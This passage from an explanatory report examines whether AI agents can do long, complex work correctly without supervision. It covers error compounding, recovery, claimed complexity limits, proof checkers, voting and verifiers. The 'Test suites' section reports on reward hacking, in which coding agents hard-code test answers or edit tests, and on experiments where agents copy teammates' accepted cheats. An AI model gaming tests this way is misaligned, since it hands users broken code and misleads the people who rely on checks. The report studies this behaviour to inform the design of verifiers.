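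The models were also old. The three proprietary ones, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were small and cheap when they came out, and the open ones included Llama 3.2 1B, which failed every tool task. The results show how abruptly an agent can fail beyond the lengths tested, but not at what length current agents would fail.

### Short and long tasks in three kinds of work

More recent models did much better on more realistic tasks. For *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), ten open models attempted 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks ranged from those that take a person at most five minutes to those that take two hours or more. With two scaffolds and three attempts at each task, the study covers 23,392 episodes, or single attempts. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded with the simpler scaffold:

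| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 94% | 94% | 82% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 96% | 79% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93% | 93% | 85% | 80% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 48% | 22% | 34% |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Average of all ten | 76% | 60% | 51% | 52% |

The three best models scored only about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the longest tasks than on the shortest. MiniMax M2.5 scored 94% on tasks that take a human five minutes and 83% on tasks that take two hours. If its error rate per minute of human work had been constant, it would have scored about 22% on the two-hour tasks.

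Khanal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reliability declines faster than the formula predicts. They cite the results for Qwen3 30B and Mistral Nemo, two of the weaker models, and assume that the 30–120 minute tasks have about four times as many steps as the shortest ones. Under the same assumption, eight of the ten models did better on the 30–120 minute tasks than the formula predicts, and only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air did worse. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a universal collapse in reliability than for one.

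They also suggest that errors accelerate because a confused agent stays confused. As evidence, they report that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part of the job in 1% of attempts at the shortest tasks and 25% of attempts at the longest. But an agent that fails that early has had little time to accumulate errors, so a more natural explanation is that the long tasks were harder from the start.

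The kind of work mattered more than its length. Khanal and colleagues scored each task from 0 to 1, giving partial credit for each completed part. The average score for software fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while for document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. Much of a person's time on documents goes into reading, which a model does almost instantly.

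Some failures on long software tasks may be due to the test itself, since the scaffold limited every attempt to a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of text. Giving the agents a notepad for important observations did not help any of the ten models with long tasks.

None of these studies includes a model from the second half of 2026, so evidence of later progress has to come from other work, such as METR's finding that models like GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If each step is five minutes of human work, a 40-hour task has 480 steps, and a 50% chance of completing it requires a success rate of about 99.86% per step. That figure is only illustrative, and it counts a step as successful if the agent makes a mistake and later repairs it. But agents with Mittal's average of 61% per step would have no realistic chance of completing such a task.

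### Errors that cluster

At the same average error rate, an agent completes more long tasks if its errors are concentrated in a few of them than if they are independent. Suppose the shop's agent migrates many databases in 100 steps each and gets 99% of all steps right. If its errors are scattered at random, 37% of the migrations succeed. Suppose instead that one database in 20 uses an odd date format, and the agent gets a fifth of the steps wrong on those databases and none wrong on the rest. It still gets 99% of steps right overall, but 95% of the migrations succeed.

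Agents seem to fall between these extremes. When METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks close to its time horizon, only about a third of the tasks had a mix of successes and failures. With scattered errors alone, nearly all of them should have. Raising the average accuracy per step to the power of *n* can therefore make an agent look much worse than it is. Clustered errors are also easier to work around, as with the steady refund agent.

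*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, concludes that failures compound nonlinearly with task length. This would happen under almost any model of failure, including *p*<sup>n</sup>, so the finding doesn't show whether errors are scattered or clustered.

### How recovery changes the sum

The premise that every error is fatal is the least realistic of the three, at least for coding agents. An agent that misspells a variable can run the program, read the error message and correct the spelling, so the mistake doesn't make the task fail.

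If the agent is right with probability *p* on each step and repairs a share *c* of its errors, its effective success rate is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*).

Better error recovery can lengthen the tasks an agent can do even if it makes as many mistakes as before. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs none of its errors has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. If it catches and repairs 90% of its errors, only 0.1% of steps remain wrong. Its chance of completing 100 steps then rises to 90%, and the task length it has a 50% chance of completing grows from 69 steps to 693. Repairing just half of its errors would raise the chance of completing 100 steps to 61%.

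METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. This agrees with Cotra's suggestion that noticing and correcting errors is one of the few abilities that models lacked. Ord, by contrast, originally concluded from the half-life model that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes, but that inference weakened once a constant error rate no longer fit the data.

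Agents often have time to recover from an error. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) took 60 failed coding attempts and restarted the agent many times from different points in each, to see how often it could still succeed. The most damaging step came a median of 27% of the way through the attempt, but the point after which the agent could no longer recover came a median of 19 steps later.

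The same study shows why agents often don't fix their mistakes. In 24 of the 60 attempts, the agent got no explicit sign of failure after its first edit, and it usually went on to submit a repair that didn't work. An agent is much more likely to fix a mistake that produces an error message.

Serval's counter experiment tests the value of such a signal on its own. Around step 100, Serval changed the model's last answer to make the count ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. When the software stated the correct count before every record, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. This small model could use the correct count when given it but could not detect its own error. The software had a perfect record of the count, which few real jobs provide.

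The 90% in the example is hard to reach when errors come from a misunderstanding. If the shop's agent has misread the returns policy, it may repeat the misreading when it checks its decision and approve the decision again. Repairs can also introduce errors. If the agent wrongly "corrects" one good step in 1,000, its effective error rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.2%, and its chance of completing 100 steps falls from 90% to 82%.

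Recovery also depends on being able to undo the step. A coding agent can restore an earlier version of a file. If a refund agent sends $500 to the wrong customer, it may not be able to get the money back even if it notices the mistake two steps later, so it has to catch such errors before it acts.

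## Does computational complexity set a limit on what agents can do correctly?

Even an agent that repaired all its slips would fail at a task that needed more computation than it can perform. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that language models reach this limit early. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, wrote the paper with his son Varin in July 2025, but few people noticed it until *Wired* covered it in January 2026. Other outlets then presented it as a mathematical proof that agents cannot work, as Landymore did in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. Gizmodo warned of a "Mathematical Wall" in its headline, which Arnold (2026) repeated in March in *AI and Hitting a Math Wall*.

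A valid proof would be important to the two-of-three claim because it would apply to every later model. This proof is invalid, but related theorems establish limits on what a model can do without working step by step.

### The argument

Complexity theory studies how the work a task needs grows with the size of the input, *n*. If a method takes O(*n*³) operations, the number of operations grows at most in proportion to *n*³, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by about eight. The notation ignores constant factors.

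A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of *d* numbers. It then compares the tokens with one another. For *N* tokens, this comparison takes about *N*²·*d* operations. Sikka and Sikka's argument has four steps:

1. A model performs about *N*²·*d* operations on a prompt of *N* tokens, whatever the prompt asks for.
2. Some tasks need more operations than that. Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 that a larger time allowance always makes some additional problems solvable.
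3. A model or agent given such a task must therefore get it wrong. Under Theorem 1, this happens whenever the prompt contains a task of complexity O(*n*³) or higher, where *n* is smaller than *N*.
4. A second agent cannot check the answer, because checking also takes too many operations.

According to Theorem 1, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate", but the paper uses that word broadly enough to include answers that are correct by accident. A correct answer therefore wouldn't refute the theorem, even though it would satisfy a buyer. A model can also admit that it doesn't know, which is why, Landymore reports, OpenAI researchers rejected the idea that hallucinations are inevitable.

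### The theorem's own numbers

Suppose a prompt of 1,000 tokens describes a road network of 100 towns and asks for the shortest distance between every pair. If *d* is 4,096, the budget *N*²·*d* is about 4.1 billion operations. The standard Floyd–Warshall method, one of Sikka and Sikka's examples of a cubic task, needs about 100³ steps, or one million. Theorem 1 implies that the model must fail, even though its budget is about 4,000 times what the task requires.

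This holds for other values too. Because *n* is smaller than *N*, *n*³ can exceed *N*²·*d* only when the prompt is longer than *d* tokens. Exponential tasks exceed the budget at much smaller input sizes. A set of 32 items has 4.3 billion subsets, so listing them would take more than 4.1 billion operations.

The formula also greatly understates how much a model computes. Sikka and Sikka measured a Llama model with about 3.2 billion parameters and found that it performs 109 billion operations on a 17-token prompt. With this model's *d* of 3,072, their formula gives less than one million. They dropped a term, *N*·*d*², because *N* is usually larger than *d* in modern uses. But on short prompts, nearly all the work is multiplying by the model's parameters, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 109 billion for 17 tokens.

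A larger budget is still finite, so some tasks must exceed it. The argument therefore depends on whether a model has to finish the task within a single budget.

### One pass or many

Computational complexity doesn't limit what agents can do correctly, because a model generates text one token at a time and performs a new pass for each token. A commenter called hwayne, replying to yonkeltron's forum post *Hallucination Stations*, compared the argument for a limit to saying that a processor can't sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work per clock cycle, even though it can sort the list over enough cycles.

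In the example above, if the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning after its 1,000-token prompt, *N* grows to 11,000. By Sikka and Sikka's formula, the budget rises to about 500 billion operations, 121 times as many as before. An agent can also write a ten-line program and run it on an ordinary computer, in which case most of the computation happens outside the model.

One of their examples asks for every possible string of *k* tokens from a given set. As *k* grows, the list becomes too long for people and computers, as well as models, to produce. But they also claim that a model cannot calculate how many such strings there are. With two tokens and strings of length 20, the answer is 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, which anyone can find by starting at 1 and doubling 20 times.

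Sikka and Sikka give two reasons why reasoning models don't escape the limit. The first is that a single step may need more computation than a pass provides. This would be a problem only if the step were indivisible, and a model can break its work into very simple steps, as a computer program does. The second is that developers allow far too few reasoning tokens for many complex tasks. That is true of some tasks, but it is a limit on time and money, and a larger allowance relaxes it.

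They also concede that several language models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities" than one. This is hard to reconcile with Theorem 1, which explicitly covers agents, because two copies of a model are the same model run twice, and an agent runs its model many times. Landymore reports that Vishal Sikka told *Wired* of AI agents that "there is no way they can be reliable", but also that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". Tools, memory and a loop are such components, and every agent has them.

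### Solving and checking

The fourth step of the argument matters most for autonomy, since an agent that could check its own work would need less human review. Sikka and Sikka give the example of a travelling salesperson who has to visit 20 cities and return home. There are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible round trips. A computer that examined a billion routes per second would need about two years to confirm that a proposed route is the shortest by comparing it with all the others.

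By contrast, checking that the route is under 3,000 kilometres takes only 20 additions. For a very large class of problems, a proposed solution is easy to check even though finding one may be extremely hard. As hwayne objected, Sikka and Sikka treat the time needed to solve a problem as if it were the time needed to check a solution.

Even proving that the route is the shortest doesn't require comparing it with every other route. Sikka and Sikka assume that the checker uses no shortcuts. A method known since 1962 finds the best routes through small groups of cities and extends them to larger groups, which takes about *n*²·2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. For 20 cities, that is 420 million steps, about a tenth of the 4.1 billion operations in the earlier budget.

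Matrix multiplication, another of their examples, is also easier to check than to do. For two matrices *A* and *B* with 1,000 rows and columns each, the schoolbook method needs a billion multiplications. A program can check a claimed product *C* by picking a random column *r* of zeros and ones and testing whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*, which takes about three million multiplications. If *C* is wrong, each test has at least an even chance of revealing it, so an error has less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 20 tests.

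Some results are hard to check. Sikka and Sikka rightly mention large software systems, which can have too many possible states for anyone to examine them all. This is a reason to look at how well agents' work can be checked in practice, but no theorem rules out such checks in general.

### What a single pass cannot do

Other researchers have proved sounder limits on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Their results concern how many operations must happen one after another, which matters more here than the total number. Finding all the distances in a road network takes many operations, but a computer can do a lot of them at the same time. It has to follow a chain of references one step at a time, even though there are few steps, because each depends on the one before.

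*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single transformer layer cannot reliably compose functions if the number of possible inputs is larger than the layer's number of parameters. Composing functions means using the answer to one question to ask the next. For example, finding the birth date of Frédéric Chopin's father requires first identifying the father (Quanta Magazine, *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*). Modern models have dozens of layers, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly.

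*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the limit to deeper models. A transformer with *L* layers cannot compose *L* functions over a prompt of *n* tokens if

*Hdp* ≤ *n*<sup>2<sup>−4*L*</sup></sup>,

where *H* is the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that compare tokens), *d* is their dimension and *p* is the number of bits in each stored value. This was the first such proof for multi-layer models that didn't rely on an unproved conjecture. But with 32 heads, a dimension of 128 and 16-bit values, even a two-layer model would meet the condition only for prompts of about 10<sup>1233</sup> tokens. No such prompt will ever exist. Models may well fail on far shorter ones, but this theorem doesn't show it.

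*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a result with more practical relevance. One pass through a transformer amounts to a shallow circuit, in which the number of sequential operations stays fixed however long the input is. In one example, somebody repeatedly rearranges five cups, each time using one of 60 permitted shuffles. A model reads the list of shuffles and has to say where every cup ends up. If a standard conjecture about shallow circuits is true, then for a long enough list such a circuit can do no better than guess, which gives the right answer one time in 60. The task needs only one small step per shuffle, far fewer than *N*²·*d* operations, so counting operations would wrongly suggest that it is easy.

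A model can solve the puzzle by writing down the position of the cups after each shuffle. He and colleagues trained small transformers to do this, and the models solved the puzzle at every length tested. When the researchers erased the written steps before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance. On two sets of mathematics problems, erasing the reasoning lowered the accuracy of larger open models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Reordering the sentences in the reasoning did not lower accuracy, perhaps because the answer was still readable.

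According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers allowed to write a polynomial number of intermediate steps can solve exactly the problems in the class P. These are the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Transformers that write intermediate steps can therefore, in principle, do all the cubic tasks that Theorem 1 rules out. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can imitate any computer program. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) surveys the proofs.

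These results show that suitable parameters exist, but they don't show that training will find them. Haotian Ye, who worked on a similar proof, gave the same warning to Quanta Magazine. A model might also need more steps than its developer allows. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), which tested models on 300 logic puzzles, GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many at its highest reasoning setting as with no reasoning. But 35% of requests at that setting ended in a timeout or technical error before the model answered, and the best models in the test solved only 27% of the puzzles.

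Long reasoning can also fail on tasks that require keeping track of a changing state. Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models on such tasks and found that their accuracy without tools fell below 50% after 19 to 31 steps. On the PermutationProbe test, models reasoning in text alone scored 17–42%, while those with tools scored 76–94%. Yiu attributes the failures to the transformer architecture, partly because further training barely helped. If so, the limit applies to the model on its own, and an agent with tools can largely avoid it.

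### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

To support their view of reasoning models, Sikka and Sikka cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), an Apple study by Shojaee, Farajtabar and colleagues that tested models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. Models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had not reached their token limit.

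Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the study counted the models' answers as failures. On the Tower of Hanoi, some models stopped early and explained that the full list of moves would be too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

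Lawsen ran only a few trials, and a model may have memorised such a famous program. Answer length also doesn't fully explain the collapse, because Lawsen estimates that 64,000 tokens are enough to write out the moves for 12 disks, and most models failed before reaching nine disks.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found that both sides were partly right. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so it never had to write a long answer, and it still began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. But the number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty. The model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves, and had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are very few ways to succeed.

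A sudden collapse on the Tower of Hanoi is also what the *p*<sup>n</sup> formula for independent errors predicts, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | 99% success per move | 99.9% success per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 0% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% |

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, observed similar collapses when they tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles. They assume that genuine reasoning would degrade gradually, so they take an abrupt decline as a sign that models are matching patterns. But the formula behind this table, which they also give, produces a steep decline without any change in how the model works. The collapse on this puzzle could therefore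 come from either pattern matching or ordinary slips.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that overcame such slips. Using the small model GPT-4.1 mini, it solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. In each call, the model was given only the current position, the previous move and a general strategy, and was asked for the next move. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, and threw out answers that were badly formatted or too long.

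If each answer is correct with probability *p*, errors are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, the correct move wins a vote with a lead of *k* with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

With *p* at 99.9%, a system without voting would have practically no chance of getting through a million moves. Voting with *k* = 3 reduces the chance of any wrong move in the whole solution to about 0.1%. In practice, errors weren't fully independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

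This is an impressive demonstration that a system built on language models can complete a long calculation correctly. It is much weaker evidence about office work, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. Voting also wouldn't help an agent that misreads a returns policy the same way every time.

### Limits on any computation

Some tasks are beyond every language model, however long it reasons. No method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that any model must fail on infinitely many such questions, and points out that practical tasks, such as checking whether a loop will end, can have the same limit. But Alan Turing's 1936 proof covers all mechanical procedures, so the limit also applies to ordinary software and to a programmer who follows a fixed method.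 Programmers work around it by writing loops that obviously end and by setting time limits on the others.

Tasks that can be solved in principle may still take too long, such as proving that a delivery route with thousands of stops is the shortest possible. But a delivery company can use a route that is short enough, and an agent can find one without supervision.

Most jobs people want to give to agents are nowhere near these limits. A shop's agent needs perhaps a dozen additions and subtractions to work out the refund for two items from a five-item order paid partly with a gift card. If it pays the wrong amount, it probably misread the policy or missed a record, and complexity theory gives no reason why a better agent couldn't avoid that.

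## Can checking the work secure all three properties?

A shop can use an agent that sometimes misreads the returns policy if something catches the wrong refunds before the money leaves. A verifier is anything that does this checking, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. If the verifier is automatic and good enough, an error-prone agent could do complex work correctly without supervision, and the two-of-three claim would be false. Verified mathematics already comes close to this, but most office work doesn't because nobody can specify exactly what a correct result is.

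### Is a checked agent still autonomous?

This report defines autonomy as how much an agent does before a person checks or approves it, so an agent checked only by a program is still autonomous, even if the program blocks 300 wrong refunds overnight. Similarly, an accountant is still working alone when software rejects entries that don't balance.

The objection is that checking still depends on people, because someone has to decide in advance what counts as correct. If a programmer spends two days writing tests for a job that the agent then finishes in an hour, the programmer has done most of the judging before the agent starts. Rejected work also often goes to an employee.

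Both answers are right about some verifiers, depending mostly on how often people can reuse the check. If a shop writes a rule once and applies it to 100,000 refunds, each refund needs almost no human attention. Tests for a single piece of software may take as much attention as reviewing the software would. Checks are easiest to reuse when tasks resemble one another, so automatic checks are more useful for a specialised agent than for Narayanan's general-purpose one.

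### What a check does to the error rate

Suppose an agent gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong. The verifier catches a share *c* of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects a share *f* of the good ones. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is then

*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)].

If an agent produces 1,000 outputs and 200 are wrong, a verifier that catches 90% of errors and rejects 5% of good work lets through 20 wrong outputs and 760 good ones. About 2.6% of the accepted outputs are wrong, compared with 20% before the check.

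The same verifier is less useful on harder work. If the agent gets 600 of the 1,000 wrong, the verifier passes 60 wrong outputs and 380 correct ones, so the error rate after checking is 13.6%. It also rejects more than half of the outputs.

In the original example, the verifier rejects 220 outputs, 40 of them good. If the shop sends these to staff, the agent is autonomous on 78% of the work. The shop could instead let the agent try again. This works well if the agent is erratic, meaning that its chance of success is the same on every task and every attempt. The verifier will then eventually accept an output for every task, after an average of 1.28 attempts per task, and 2.6% of the accepted outputs will be wrong.

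Retrying is much riskier with a steady agent that always fails on the same 200 tasks, because each new attempt gives the verifier another chance to miss the error. If the verifier's misses are independent, 54 of the 200 wrong outputs pass within three attempts, and the error rate rises to 6.3%. With no limit on retries, all 200 eventually pass, so the check removes no errors. A developer should therefore cap the number of attempts and send the tasks that still fail the check to a person.

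### When agent and verifier share blind spots

The calculation so far assumes that the verifier is equally likely to catch any error. But if the agent and the verifier are the same model, both may misread the returns policy in the same way. The table shows the error rate after checking, assuming the verifier misses every shared error and catches 90% of the others. In the last column, the output has to pass two such checks.

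| Share of the agent's errors that the verifier shares | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 12.6% | 12.3% |

A second check cuts the error rate about ninefold when no errors are shared, but has almost no effect when half of them are. A company can easily miss this problem if it tests its verifier with planted mistakes, such as a wrong digit in a refund. The verifier may catch 90% of those but far fewer of the misunderstandings that cause the agent's real errors.

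### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language in which people or models write mathematical proofs as code. A program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. For a long time, writing proofs this way was too laborious for most mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

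On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge had found with Claude, was about 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Written versions of this proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, too long to check by reading. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct within a day.

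The human contribution was substantial. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof therefore combines extreme complexity and correctness with only partial autonomy.

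The same *Quanta* report contrasts it with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Where one of those results has a Lean proof of the full theorem, a model has done complex work correctly with very little human involvement. This is strong evidence that the three properties can sometimes go together. The model doesn't need a high success rate, because if 999 of 1,000 attempts are wrong and the checker rejects all 999, none of the accepted proofs is wrong, and the failures only use up computing time.

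A proof checker can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right, in which *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> never equals *c*<sup>n</sup> for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

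That slip is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement in Lean. A slip that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the author had typed "*n* is less than 0", no natural number would meet the condition, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of a statement that has no bearing on Fermat's problem.

A milder problem appeared in OpenAI's October release. Buzzard counts about 38 results, out of 290 with Lean code, for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the conjecture itself, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code might assume that a computer had checked it.

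Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib before the proof existed. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the result. The additional checkers matter because Lean's own kernel has had at least one bug that could let a false proof through. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

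People therefore had to judge a short statement and its definitions instead of 17 million lines. Sometimes, though, the definitions are also hard to check. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate of them carefully.

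The user may also want more than correctness. Mathematicians want to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the Lean code doesn't explain that. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen unproved assumptions.

A shop can use the method for a few properties that it can state exactly. Software can guarantee that no refund exceeds what the customer paid and that no order gets two refunds, but not that the kettle really arrived broken.

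### Voting over tiny steps

Voting uses agreement between repeated attempts as the check, so it needs no outside standard of correctness. MAKER, the system Meyerson and colleagues used to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi in November 2025, used voting for every move and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead.

A lead of three is enough because the lead a system needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Let *p* be the chance that a single vote is right, *s* the number of steps and *t* the desired chance of finishing without a mistake. If there is one wrong alternative at each step, the lead has to be at least

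ln(*t*<sup>−1/*s*</sup> − 1) / ln((1 − *p*)/*p*).

For a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, this gives:

| Chance that a vote is right | Lead needed | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

Voting can thus produce correct answers from even a fairly poor model, but it requires running the model repeatedly. If the model gives the wrong answer more often than the right one, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

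The steps also have to be tiny. Answers count as votes for the same option only if they match exactly, and each added move makes an answer less likely to be right throughout. According to Meyerson and colleagues' formula, a model that gets 99% of moves right would need more than 10,000 times as much computation if each call had to produce 1,000 moves instead of one.

The puzzle provided nearly everything else the method needed. The prompt contained a complete strategy: if the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Every step therefore had one right answer. Three short lists of numbers described the whole position, so the model needed only those lists and the previous move. The researchers knew every correct move in advance, which let them measure the model's error rate on 10,000 sample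 steps and choose the lead before paying for the full run.

Even here, some votes shared the same error. In two published samples of wrong answers to the move that took 18 rounds, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding suspicious answers, namely those that were unusually long or badly formatted. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Repairing badly formatted answers instead of discarding them increased the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

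In a smaller experiment, the system had to work out for itself how to divide a task, the multiplication of two six-digit numbers. It voted on how to split the problem into simpler parts and reached its target of 95% accuracy. This is a step towards work without a ready-made plan, although multiplication still has one exact answer. A shop's agent might write ten different emails that all explain a refund correctly, and software that counts identical answers could not choose between them. Voting could still settle the refund amount if the model usually reads the policy correctly.

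### Test suites

Most software has no formal proof, so developers rely on tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If the tests for a refund calculator contain 40 sample orders, a program that stores the 40 answers will pass them all and fail on other orders. Coding agents sometimes write programs like this or edit the tests, which are both forms of reward hacking.

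*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on how such cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent had to submit code that failed the test or report that the test was wrong.

Only 7% of agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when they worked alone. Cheating became much more common when they were given one extra sentence, which said that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Of the 68 lone agents that received this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents that worked in teams, did not receive it, and had no teammates' work to read yet. The sentence is true of almost every automatic check, and a developer might include it without thinking about its effect.

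Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing carried a label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

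Vaid also added an AI reviewer that read the code. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats. But 172 agents saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of them went on to cheat. A customer who received only approved code would have been well protected. However, the verifier formula treats the agent's error rate *e* as fixed, and in these teams it rose when agents had seen cheating. A reviewer with a lower catch rate would have let more bad code through as the cheating spread.

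The percentages don't carry over to ordinary programming, where a program can usually pass the tests without cheating. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That result may not hold in every setting, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

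Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. With one planted cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning about the faulty test reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Finding a faulty test before agents start work is therefore much better than rejecting the cheats afterwards.

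### Model judges

A language model can assess qualities that no test covers, such as whether an explanation is clear or a research plan is sensible, but it is hard to know whether its judgement is good. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

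With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, with two scoring near chance and one below it. The human figure is also far from perfect, which suggests that part of the problem is the lack of an agreed standard. A model judge of this quality would be nearly useless for verifying open-ended research.

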